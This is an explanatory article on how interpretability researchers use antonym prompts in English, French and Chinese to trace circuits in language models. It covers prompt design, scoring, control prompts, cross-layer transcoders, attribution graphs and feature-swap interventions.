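# Antonym completion as a probe of language model computation: "the opposite of small is big" across languages

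## The antonym prompt and how a transformer completes it

Antonym completion is a small test task from interpretability research, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. A researcher gives a language model a sentence that stops just short of an antonym, and then examines which internal parts of the model produce the missing word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used three such prompts with the same meaning:

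- English: `The opposite of "small" is "`
- French: `Le contraire de "petit" est "`
- Chinese: `"小"的反义词是"` (word for word: "small"'s antonym is ")

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests the prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper lists "big" as the answer to the English prompt, although the model gave "large" the highest probability; either is correct. The model answered the French prompt with "grand" and the Chinese prompt with a word that the paper translates as "big".

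We can't tell from these answers how the model arrived at them. "Small" and "big" are paired many times in a large language model's training text, so the model may have stored the pair and may reproduce it when prompted. Alternatively, it may have a general way of producing opposites, which it applies to "small" as it would to "hot" or "early". It could also have separate mechanisms for English, French and Chinese, or one mechanism for all three, with only the choice of the final word differing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the study, describes these last two possibilities as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, or a core common to all languages.

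### Why researchers chose so simple a task

Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits (the connected internal parts that produce an answer) behind a prompt of only tens of words. The antonym prompts are shorter, and the answer is a single word, so the researcher has only one prediction to explain. Because the prompt ends with a quotation mark, the next word should be the answer. Otherwise, the model could reasonably continue with "not" or "usually".

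The task also translates well, because English, French and Chinese all have everyday words for "small" and "big" and an ordinary way of asking for an opposite. The three prompts share quotation marks but no words, and the Chinese one is in a different script. If the same internal component is active in all three and affects the answer, it is very unlikely to be responding to spelling.

Finally, the task comes apart neatly. Lindsey and colleagues divide it into an operation (the relation that the prompt asks for, here "opposite"), an operand (the word to which the relation applies, here "small") and a language. A researcher can vary these more or less one at a time:

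| Part changed | Prompt | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The opposite of "small" is " | big, large |
| Operation | A synonym of "small" is " | little |
| Operand | The opposite of "hot" is " | cold |
| Output language | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |

The last row is less controlled than the others because translating the prompt changes the language of both the question and the answer. Separating the two requires either a mixed-language prompt or a change inside the model.

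This structure lets researchers test whether the model is merely recalling the sentence. If the model handles the operand "small" separately, replacing its internal representation with that of "hot" partway through the computation should produce "cold". If the model has memorised the sentence as a whole, no part of the computation represents "small" alone, and the replacement should have no sensible effect. However, a model with a stored table of antonym pairs could arguably pass the same test, so success would rule out only memorisation of the whole sentence.

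### From tokens to the next word

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a special character. The English prompt would typically have eight tokens, one for each of its five words and three quotation marks. Common words tend to be single tokens, but Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the French "contraire" as two, "contr" and "aire", which it must combine to represent "opposite".

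Each token enters the model as a vector, i.e. a long list of numbers, from a learned table. This vector, the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. A stack of layers then adds to the stream, one layer after another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e$$

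where *e* is the embedding, *a* the output of the layer's attention component and *m* the output of its MLP. Llama 3.1 8B, the open model in their main experiments, has 32 such layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Because the update is a sum, whatever an early layer writes at the position of "small" remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it, large for some and close to zero for most, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. The model predicts the answer to the antonym prompt at the last quotation mark. The embedding of a quotation mark contains no information about size or opposites, so attention has to bring that information from earlier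 positions.

A position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, because the model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, and a position with access to later tokens could just copy the answer. Word order therefore limits where the model can compute the antonym. In the English and French prompts, the word for "opposite" comes before the word for "small", so the model could in principle start computing the antonym at "small" itself. In the Chinese prompt, 小 ("small") comes first, when nothing yet indicates that the prompt is about antonyms, so the model can combine the word with the operation only at 反义词 ("antonym") or later.

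The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, and adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream in proportion to that number. The output of the MLP is the sum over all its neurons,

$$m = \sum_k h_k w_k$$

with $h_k$ the activation of neuron *k* and $w_k$ its output vector. A neuron that responds to words about size might, for example, write a vector that makes other size words more likely further on.

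After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_u e^{y_u}}$$

Here $y_t$ is the logit of token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the logit of "large" exceeds that of "big" by 2, "large" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Researchers therefore often measure how an internal change affects a logit difference. For verb agreement, for example, Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong verb form ("is" after "The parents") from that of the right one ("are").

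### Neurons, features and interventions

An activation is a number. To find out what it represents, researchers collect the texts on which it is high. The results for individual neurons are often confusing because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*, is that models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Much recent work therefore uses features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, i.e. a particular combination of many activations, that responds to one recognisable property such as smallness.

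To find features, researchers train a second, much wider network on the activations of the first. This sparse dictionary takes activations *h*, computes feature values *z*, and from these reconstructs activations in the model:

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The function *f* prevents negative values. Training favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low. There are often at least 32 times as many features as activations, so each feature can be specific. A person or another language model later assigns labels such as "small" after reading the texts on which a feature is active. These labels are interpretations, and Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate them is an open question.

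Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are a better unit of analysis than earlier comparisons suggested. They say those comparisons measured the MLP at the wrong point, after it had mixed its neurons' activations, and used a noisy method to estimate which units matter. When they changed both, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs, a circuit about as small as those built from learned features. Neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas a learned dictionary reproduces the model imperfectly. But verb agreement is a regular contrast between two forms, so the result may not carry over to word meaning.

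An active unit, of whatever kind, does not necessarily contribute to the model's answer. A feature for smallness will presumably be active on the word "small" in many kinds of sentences, including many whose next word has nothing to do with size. It could also be active in the antonym prompt without contributing to "big". To test whether it contributes, a researcher performs an intervention, which means overwriting a chosen activation while the model is running, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. In the software library of Hanna and colleagues, an intervention is a list of four numbers. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3, to 5.0.

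Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it does so. This correlation would also appear if the model had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin and the Texas features were a by-product. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%, which is hard to explain unless the state plays a part in the computation. Their trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so stored associations and intermediate steps can evidently contribute to the same answer.

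A model's answers alone can reveal a fair amount, according to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who credit purely behavioural experiments with the discovery of many phenomena in language models. Enough varied prompts can rule out some explanations. For instance, a memorised sentence about "small" cannot explain a correct answer for a rare adjective. But a memorised sentence, a table of pairs and a general operation would all produce "large" as the opposite of "small", and the model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to which one it used. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, it answered correctly and then described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The internal trace showed a different procedure, in which one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

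### Antonyms in earlier research

Antonyms were a problem for computational linguists well before transformers. Programs such as word2vec (2013) learn word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and they tend to place "hot" close to "cold" because both appear near "water" and "weather". These vectors became known for a kind of arithmetic: adding the difference between "man" and "woman" to "king" gives roughly "queen". Oppositeness fits this scheme badly. If adding a fixed vector *d* to "small" gives "big", then adding *d* again should give "small", since that is the opposite of "big". This means that 2*d* = 0, so *d* must be zero.

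In 2023, researchers returned to antonyms as a task for studying in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick examined the link with word vectors in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) used antonym generation to study function vectors, which they extract from attention heads and insert elsewhere to trigger a task. Their preprint appeared in October 2023, on the same day as *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* by Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined individual attention heads across 13 models.

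Anthropic published the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its three translated prompts, on March 27, 2025. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the study's method, the attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's weights, and later work has used models they can inspect or train themselves. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym task in nine languages on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

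## Choosing words, wordings and controls

A researcher studying antonym completion has to choose word pairs, a sentence to put them in, languages, a list of acceptable answers and comparison prompts. It is easy to mistake an error in any of these for a finding about the model. For example, if the list of acceptable answers contains only "big", a model that predicts "large" appears to have failed.

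### Word pairs

Linguists commonly divide opposites into three kinds, which Ding (2014), in a doctoral thesis on the subject, names as follows:

- Gradable opposites, such as "small" and "big", are the two ends of a scale. A dog can be very small, smaller than another dog, or neither small nor big.
- Complementary opposites, such as "alive" and "dead", leave no middle ground. An animal that is not alive is dead.
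- Relational opposites, or converses, such as "buy" and "sell", describe one event from two sides. If Ann sells Ben a car, Ben buys a car from Ann.

Ding argues that earlier work on this classification did not make the differences clear enough. Some pairs are hard to place. For example, "open" and "shut" look complementary, but a door can be half open.

Researchers who use the antonym prompt have mostly chosen gradable adjectives. Arora and colleagues used "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold". Such words are common and have everyday equivalents in most languages, but each end of the scale tends to have several near-synonyms. Complementary pairs often have fewer acceptable answers, but many differ only by a prefix, as "possible" and "impossible" do. A model could produce the answer by adding "im-", which is a different task from finding an unrelated word. Relational pairs are less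 clear-cut. For example, an opposites quiz included with the free operating system FreeBSD accepts "take", "receive" and "get" as opposites of "give".

One reason a word can have several good opposites is that the opposite has synonyms, as with "big" and "large". English speakers tend to pair "large" with "small" and "big" with "little", which may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku was more likely to output "large" than "big" as the opposite of "small". *Referential and Contextual Meaning of Adjectives* (2010) discusses the problem of choosing among these four words when translating into English.

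The other reason is that the operand has several senses. The FreeBSD quiz accepts "heavy" or "dark" for "light", and "new" or "young" for "old". The opposite of a loud voice can be a quiet one or a soft one. In the study of antonym heads across 13 models, the word list paired "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard", so when an attention head in the model Pythia-1b mapped "loud" to "soft", the scoring counted this as an error.

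Careless pairs are easy to find in existing datasets. The instructions in Hugging Face's *task1509 evalution antonyms*, a set of antonym questions, specify that the input is an adjective, but the first worked example is the noun "accident", with "purpose" as its opposite. For another item, "division", the only accepted answer is "whole". A model that answered "unity" or "multiplication" would get no credit, and its low score would be weak evidence of how well it handles opposites.

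Using both members of each pair as operands, as Arora and colleagues did, helps because a model that had learned to answer "big" to any question about size would pass on "small" but fail on "big".

### The sentence frame

A researcher can prompt for an opposite with a statement, a question or examples. The statement `The opposite of "small" is "` suits a model that only continues text. Arora and colleagues studied a chat-tuned model, so they asked "What is the opposite of big?" and began the model's reply with "Answer:". Both prompts end at a point where little except the answer is likely to follow.

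Todd and colleagues gave their models example pairs followed by a new word, without naming the relation. A prompt of this type has the form

$$p = [(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N), x_q]$$

where each $y$ is the opposite of its $x$ and the model has to supply the opposite of $x_q$. Such a list needs no word for "opposite", so it avoids the question of how best to phrase the request in each language. However, it is longer and therefore harder to trace, and the model has to work out what the task is before doing it. A failure could come from either step.

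If the prompt doesn't end with an opening quotation mark, words such as "not" can take a good deal of probability from the answer. Hanna and colleagues gave the small open model Gemma-2 (2B) the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model assigned a probability of 44% to "Austin", 8% to "not" and 5% to "the". Either of the last two could still begin a correct continuation that names the capital a few words later.

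The opening quotation mark also determines which token represents the answer. In most tokenisers, a word in running text includes the space before it, so " big" and "big" are different tokens with separate logits. The expected token is " big" after the bare word `is` and "big" after an opening quotation mark. A researcher who looks up the wrong one will find a probability near zero on a prompt that the model answers correctly. A stray space at the end of the prompt causes a similar problem, because the space normally belongs to the next token. The operand is also affected, since "small" has no space before it inside quotation marks but does in an unquoted question, so the two frames may start from different embeddings.

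French printers normally use « and » as quotation marks, and Chinese text usually has curved ones. Using straight marks in every prompt keeps the frames alike but makes the French and Chinese versions slightly unusual. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues found features at the final position that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, so the mark can help indicate the output language.

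### Languages and word order

French and Chinese complement each other as comparisons with English. French shares the Latin alphabet and much vocabulary with English, so some of the overlap in how the model processes the two languages could come from spelling. Comparing English with Chinese largely removes that possibility, but Chinese also differs from English in grammar and word order.

Translations of simple words are rarely exact. IDS's *Entry 12-560 "small, little"*, a page from a dictionary that compares many languages, lists one French word, "petit", but two Spanish ones, "chico" and "pequeño", so writing a Spanish prompt requires choosing between them. Even single equivalents differ in their range of meanings: "petit" also means "short" when it describes a person, and 小 can mean "young". French adjectives also change with gender, so the list of answers may have to include "grande"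 as well as "grand".

A model can also be weak in a language. If it answers the Hindi prompt wrongly, its internal activity on that prompt is poor evidence of how it finds opposites in Hindi. For this reason, Todd and colleagues analysed only prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer first. This makes the analysis cleaner, but the results apply only to prompts the model answers correctly.

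Word order has a more fundamental effect, because attention is causal, i.e. it never carries information from later positions back to earlier ones. The residual stream at position *j* after layer *i* is therefore a function of the tokens up to *j* and nothing else:

$$r_j^{(i)} = F_i(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_j)$$

The Chinese prompt in the 2025 study, `"小"的反义词是"`, has the operand first, unlike the English and French ones. This is the usual Chinese wording, because the particle 的 links a preceding modifier to the noun that follows, as the English 's does in "small's antonym". Compare it with the corresponding request for a synonym:

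- Antonym: `"小"的反义词是"`
- Synonym: `"小"的同义词是"`

The two prompts are identical up to and including 小. If the tokeniser also splits them alike up to that point, the formula above implies that every activation at 小 is identical in every layer, so nothing at that position can represent the request for an antonym. In English, the activations at "small" can differ between the prompts because "The opposite of" or "A synonym of" comes before it.

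A difference between English and Chinese at the operand may therefore be an effect of word order. A researcher can check this by reversing the English sentence to `"small" is the opposite of "`, which puts the operand first, as in Chinese, and keeps "big" as the expected completion. If the difference disappears, word order probably caused most of it.

### Accepted answers and scores

The researcher should list the acceptable answers before running the model, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever it produces. A short list treats reasonable answers such as "large" or "huge" as errors, while a longer one may let in doubtful opposites of "small", such as "tall". The same decision arises for synonyms. Lindsey and colleagues count French "minuscule" and a Chinese word for "tiny" as suitable alternatives to "small".

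There are three common ways to score the result, and a made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose that the logits are 14 for "big", 13 for "large" and 11 for "small". If only these words compete, the softmax gives

$$p(\text{big}) = \frac{e^{14}}{e^{14} + e^{13} + e^{11}} \approx 0.70$$

and about 0.26 for "large" and 0.04 for "small". Top-answer accuracy asks only whether the most probable word is on the list, and here it is. The total probability of the accepted answers is 0.70 + 0.26 = 0.96. The logit difference between "big" and "small" is 14 − 11 = 3.

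Now suppose that an intervention lowers the logit of "big" by 2. Alternatively, suppose that the researcher leaves out the quotation mark that opens the answer and "not" enters the competition with a logit of 15. The scores, again purely illustrative, would be:

| Situation | Top answer | Probability of "big" or "large" | Logit of "big" minus "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | big | 0.96 | 3 |
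| "big" lowered by 2 | large | 0.91 | 1 |
| "not" added at 15 | not | 0.33 | 3 |

When the intervention lowers "big", a researcher who accepts only that word will score the model's answer as changing from right to wrong, although the model still strongly favours a correct answer. The total probability barely changes. The logit difference falls by two thirds, which shows the large effect on "big" but not that "large" took its place. In the last row, the badly chosen frame doesn't affect the logit difference, so this measure can't show that the model no longer gives the answer immediately.

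Accuracy is easy to understand and suits comparisons over many words. The total probability is better when there are several good answers. The logit difference is the most useful for tracing causes, partly because probabilities hardly move when the model is very confident. With only two competing words, reducing their logit difference from 10 to 8 lowers the probability of the favoured word by about 0.0003. An equal reduction from 1 to −1 lowers that word's probability from 0.73 to 0.27. To allow for both "big" and "large", a researcher can add their probabilities and divide the sum by the probability of "small". In the original example, the logarithm of this ratio is $\ln(e^3 + e^2)$, or about 3.3.

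Tracing also requires choosing which output to explain. By default, Hanna and colleagues' library starts from the ten most probable tokens or the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability, whichever has fewer tokens. In the original example, those tokens are "big" and "large". Users can choose a logit difference instead. Arora and colleagues trace from the sum of the five highest logits, which would include the logit for "small". A neuron that made all size words more likely would then score highly even if it did not favour the correct one.

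Words made of several tokens complicate every one of these measures. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the French "froid" ("cold") as "f" followed by "roid". The next-token prediction gives only the probability of "f", which could also begin "faible" ("weak"). For the whole word, the researcher has to multiply:

$$P(\text{froid}) = P(\text{f}) \times P(\text{roid} \mid \text{f})$$

If a model gives the first token of a word a probability of 0.6 and the second, given the first, 0.9, the probability of the whole word is 0.54. To avoid this multiplication, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), a study of Llama-2, used Chinese and English words that are single tokens, so the probability of each language's answer was the probability of one token. For other languages, the study had to allow for spaces and for several ways of splitting the same word. Keeping only single-token words makes scoring simpler, but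 it favours common words and languages that the tokeniser handles well. Split words may also make the task harder for the model.

Another approach is to let the model generate several tokens and search them for the answer. Todd and colleagues did this for ordinary sentences, counting a response as correct if the antonym appeared within five generated tokens. This allows for antonyms that are split into several tokens and for responses that put a few words before the answer, such as "the word big". But it could also count "little, not big" as correct, so it works best when someone also reads some of the responses.

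### Control prompts

A control prompt changes one part of the task so that the researcher can see what depends on it. For "small", a basic set would be:

| Control | Example | Expected answer | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym frame | A synonym of "small" is " | little | The model responds to "small" and ignores the request |
| Unrelated operand | The opposite of "hot" is " | cold | The frame alone produces a size word |
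| Opposite operand | The opposite of "big" is " | small | The model gives "big" for any question about size |
| Another language | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand | The result depends on English wording |
| No relation word | The word "small" means " | little, or a definition | "Small" brings up "big" without any request |

The synonym frame keeps the operand and much of the wording. If a feature is equally active in the synonym and antonym frames, it doesn't represent oppositeness by itself. It might represent size, or sentences about the meanings of words. The match is imperfect because the synonym frame changes "The" to "A" as well as "opposite" to "synonym".

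Replacing the operand with its opposite gives an especially close comparison, because only one word in the prompt changes and the correct answers are reversed. Arora and colleagues used similar pairs to study verb agreement, where "The parents" and "The parent" take different verb forms. They estimated a neuron's importance partly from how much its activation changed between the two sentences. This largely cancels out anything the sentences share, such as the general prediction that a verb comes next. In the antonym task, the general prediction that a size word comes next would cancel in the same way.

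The frame without a relation word measures how readily the operand alone leads to its opposite. Todd and colleagues tried several such sentences on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. After `The word "x", means`, where *x* is the test word, the model produced the antonym in only 1.5% of cases. A sentence that asked for a synonym produced antonyms 2.4% of the time. So in this model at least, naming a word seldom brought out its opposite. But these figures count only what the model wrote, so they would miss cases where the antonym became much more probable without being written.

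A logit difference can detect such a hidden tendency. Suppose the logit for "big" is 3 higher than the logit for "small" in the antonym prompt, but 2 lower in the frame without a relation word. The change in wording then shifts the difference by 5. If the logit for "big" were already 2.5 higher without the relation word, the shift would be only 0.5, and most of the model's preference would come from the association between the words.

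Lists of examples need their own control. Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". This keeps the words and layout but removes the rule linking each pair. GPT-J still answered 39% of these prompts correctly, averaged over antonyms and five other tasks, compared with 5.5% when given only the test word. These percentages cover only words that the model got right after ten correctly paired examples. Shuffled examples evidently still provide some information about the task, perhaps through the kind of words they contain, so a method that raises accuracy on them should be judged only by the gain above 39%.

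## Tracing the path from "small" to "big" and testing it

Most nodes in an attribution graph are features, and the links record how strongly each feature raised or lowered later features and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for each of the three antonym prompts. They then changed some of the features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to check whether the answer changed as the graphs predicted.

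To build a graph, researchers train a readable substitute for the model's MLPs and hold fixed the parts of the model that the substitute doesn't cover. They then calculate the links, discard the weak ones and group the features that remain. Each step leaves out something that matters for the antonym result.

### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. A sparse dictionary, by contrast, can simply describe a set of activations.

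Let $x^{(i)}$ be the residual stream as the MLP in layer *i* receives it, and $m^{(i)}$ the output of that MLP. *Circuit Tracing* defines the feature activations in layer *i* as

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{(i)}\, x^{(i)}\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ holds one direction for each feature. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so most features are inactive on any given token. The decoder then estimates the MLP's output:

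$$\hat{m}^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{i} W_{dec}^{(j \to i)}\, z^{(j)}$$

The sum runs over all layers up to *i*, which is why the transcoder is called cross-layer. A feature in layer 3 has a separate output vector for layer 3 and for each later layer.

In a per-layer transcoder, by contrast, each feature contributes to a single layer, so a concept that the model reinforces over several layers appears as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer version produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. Merging makes the graph much easier to read, but it can hide steps that the model actually takes.

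Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$\sum_i \left\lVert \hat{m}^{(i)} - m^{(i)} \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_k \tanh\left(c\, \lVert w_k^{(i)} \rVert\, z_k^{(i)}\right)$$

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises active features. In that term, $w_k^{(i)}$ is all the output vectors of feature *k* joined together. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the term roughly counts active features. The researchers choose λ and *c* to balance accuracy against sparsity.

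The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. An eight-token English antonym prompt would therefore have roughly 1,900 active features, counting a feature once for each position where it is active. The normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so the transcoder misses a substantial part of what the MLPs do. The error was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model that *Circuit Tracing* also studied.

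These errors accumulate when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs at once. In the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining it.

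### Error terms and frozen attention

To close this gap, the researchers calculate what the transcoder got wrong on the prompt they are studying and add it back. At each position and layer, the error term is

$$\varepsilon^{(i)} = m^{(i)} - \hat{m}^{(i)}$$

With these corrections, the substitute reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. It would do so even with a bad transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones. In the graph, each error term becomes a node that influences other nodes but has no inputs of its own. If "big" depended mainly on error nodes, the graph would not show what had produced the answer.

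The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. An attention pattern is how much weight a head gives to each earlier position, and normalisation rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Both normally depend on the stream in complicated ways, but once they are fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

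The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well its output vectors match the direction that the target's encoder looks for. The calculation includes output that stays at the same position and output that attention heads carry to another position. Adding all the contributions gives the target's input before the threshold:

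$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature promoting words for "large" receives 3 units of input from size features at the word "small", 1.5 from other features and 0.5 from error nodes. Size features then account for 60% of its total input of 5. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation can be done for every active feature in a real graph.

Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph leaves out the QK circuits, which determine which tokens a head attends to. It does include the OV circuits, which determine what the head passes on. The graph can therefore show that a head carried information about size from "small" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "small".

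### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which nodes matter, *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute value of every link and rescales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If *N* is the matrix of these rescaled links, the influence of every node on every other node, over paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

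In the example above, size features supply 0.6 of the input to the "large" feature. Suppose this feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the logit for "big", and the size features also supply 0.1 directly. Their total influence on "big" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Because the method uses absolute values, this score measures how much a node matters but not whether it raises or lowers the logit.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes. The default settings typically remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The number of nodes kept depends heavily on the cut-off the researcher chooses. For a prompt that asked a model to complete an acronym, a lenient cut-off kept 236 nodes and a strict one kept 27.

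The researchers then label the surviving features and group those that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D mattered, so the researchers grouped them together. They tried to automate this step but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. For the Haiku study, they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not redraw a group to improve a result.

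### The graphs for the three prompts

The English, French and Chinese graphs have much the same structure. A group of early features on the operand ("small", "petit" or 小) captures the size aspect of the word. At the final quotation mark, the middle layers contain another group, which Lindsey and colleagues call antonym features. These are active when the model is about to predict the opposite of a recent adjective. Further along the graph, "say large" features raise the probability of words meaning "large" in several languages.

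Other features track the language in parallel with this path. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, and others to the beginning of a document in that language. They activate language-specific output features, which combine with the "say large" features to favour "large", "grand" or the Chinese word for "big".

This arrangement also works with the Chinese word order, in which the request for an antonym comes after 小. The size features represent only the meaning of 小, so they don't depend on that request. The antonym features are active at the final quotation mark, after both the operation and the operand have appeared in all three prompts.

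The graphs are missing the link from the antonym features to the "say large" features. The antonym features appear to act mainly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, and the method holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues draw this link as a dotted line and describe it as a kind of counterexample to their method. Tracing it requires a separate study of the attention heads.

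### Why 20 shared features become 10

Lindsey and colleagues support their claim of shared processing with two counts of the 27 features in their multilingual groups. Of these features, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The counts differ because a feature can be active without having much effect on the answer. All 20 features were active on every prompt, but only 10 of them also survived pruning each time, meaning that they were among the most influential nodes in English, French and Chinese.

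A feature's influence can vary between languages even when its activation is nearly the same. The strength of a link depends on the frozen attention pattern, which differs for each prompt, and on the output word the graph is built for. For example, many of the multilingual "say large" features have stronger direct effects on English "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Such a feature could be active on the French prompt but contribute too little to "grand" to pass the cut-off.

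Transcoders also tend to split one concept among several specialised features. *Circuit Tracing* examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. In the antonym task, one size feature might have the largest effect on the output in English and a closely related one in Chinese. Counting individual features would then show a difference between the languages, although both features have the same role.

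The higher count has its own weakness, because some of the 20 features could be active for reasons that have little to do with "big". In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee re-examined how many active features a text shares with its translation and found that the overlap rises with the length of the text. One explanation they consider is that many of the shared activations are spurious, for instance weak ones caused by imperfections in the transcoder. The antonym prompts are very short, which should limit the problem but may not eliminate it.

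So 20 of 27 probably overstates how many features have the same function in all three languages, and 10 of 27 may understate it, because a feature just below the cut-off counts as absent. Neither figure estimates how much of the whole computation is shared, because the 27 features come from groups that the researchers had already identified as multilingual, which excludes the language-specific parts of the graphs.

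### The French graph in detail

Lindsey and colleagues describe the French graph more fully than the others. It includes a step that isn't needed in English, because "contraire" is split into two tokens, "contr" and "aire". The word is still ambiguous at "contr", which also begins "contrat" ("contract"). Both pieces are available only at "aire". The graph shows the model combining them and activating abstract features that also respond to other languages, a process researchers call detokenisation. The number of tokens in the French word makes little difference to the rest of the path.

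The French graph also contains a group labelled "predict size", which the simplified diagrams omit because its effect is weaker. These features presumably make size words in general more likely, including "petit". If so, they narrow the answer to size words without selecting the opposite.

The language path is also more complicated than the summary diagram shows. Features for French quotation marks track the language, but the model also picks up cues from other words in the prompt. This redundancy is unsurprising because every word in the sentence is French, and it means the quotation mark alone may not determine the output language.

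### Three swaps

A graph describes the substitute model, and the original might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. In each experiment, they suppressed one group of features and activated a corresponding group that they had found with another prompt.

| Swap | Position | Layers | Source of the new features | Answer after the swap |
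|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Final quotation mark | Middle | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | Synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | "small", "petit" or 小 | Early | English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" | Opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One output language to another | Final quotation mark | First few | Language features for the new language | Opposite of "small" in the new language |

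For the first of these swaps, the researchers traced the prompt `A synonym of "small" is "` and found a group of synonym features at about the same depth as the antonym features. Activating them in place of the antonym features changed the answer to a suitable synonym in all three languages, such as "minuscule" in French. The "say large" features became less active, as expected from the graph. Features upstream of the change stayed the same, which is weaker evidence because a change in one layer of a transformer can't affect earlier layers.

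The inner products between the encoder vectors of the synonym and antonym features, which measure how far two vectors point the same way, are all positive. The two groups therefore respond to somewhat similar inputs, as one might expect when both prompts ask for a word related to "small". Between their output vectors, even the lowest inner product is only slightly negative. The synonym features are thus not simply the antonym features reversed, because the two groups would then have opposite directions, and suppressing one would amount to activating the other.

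For the operand swap, the researchers had to choose among many features that seem to respond only to the word "small" or only to the word "hot". They picked the features that most influenced the answer in the graph, and these turned out to represent size and temperature. When they replaced the size features with the temperature features, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt.

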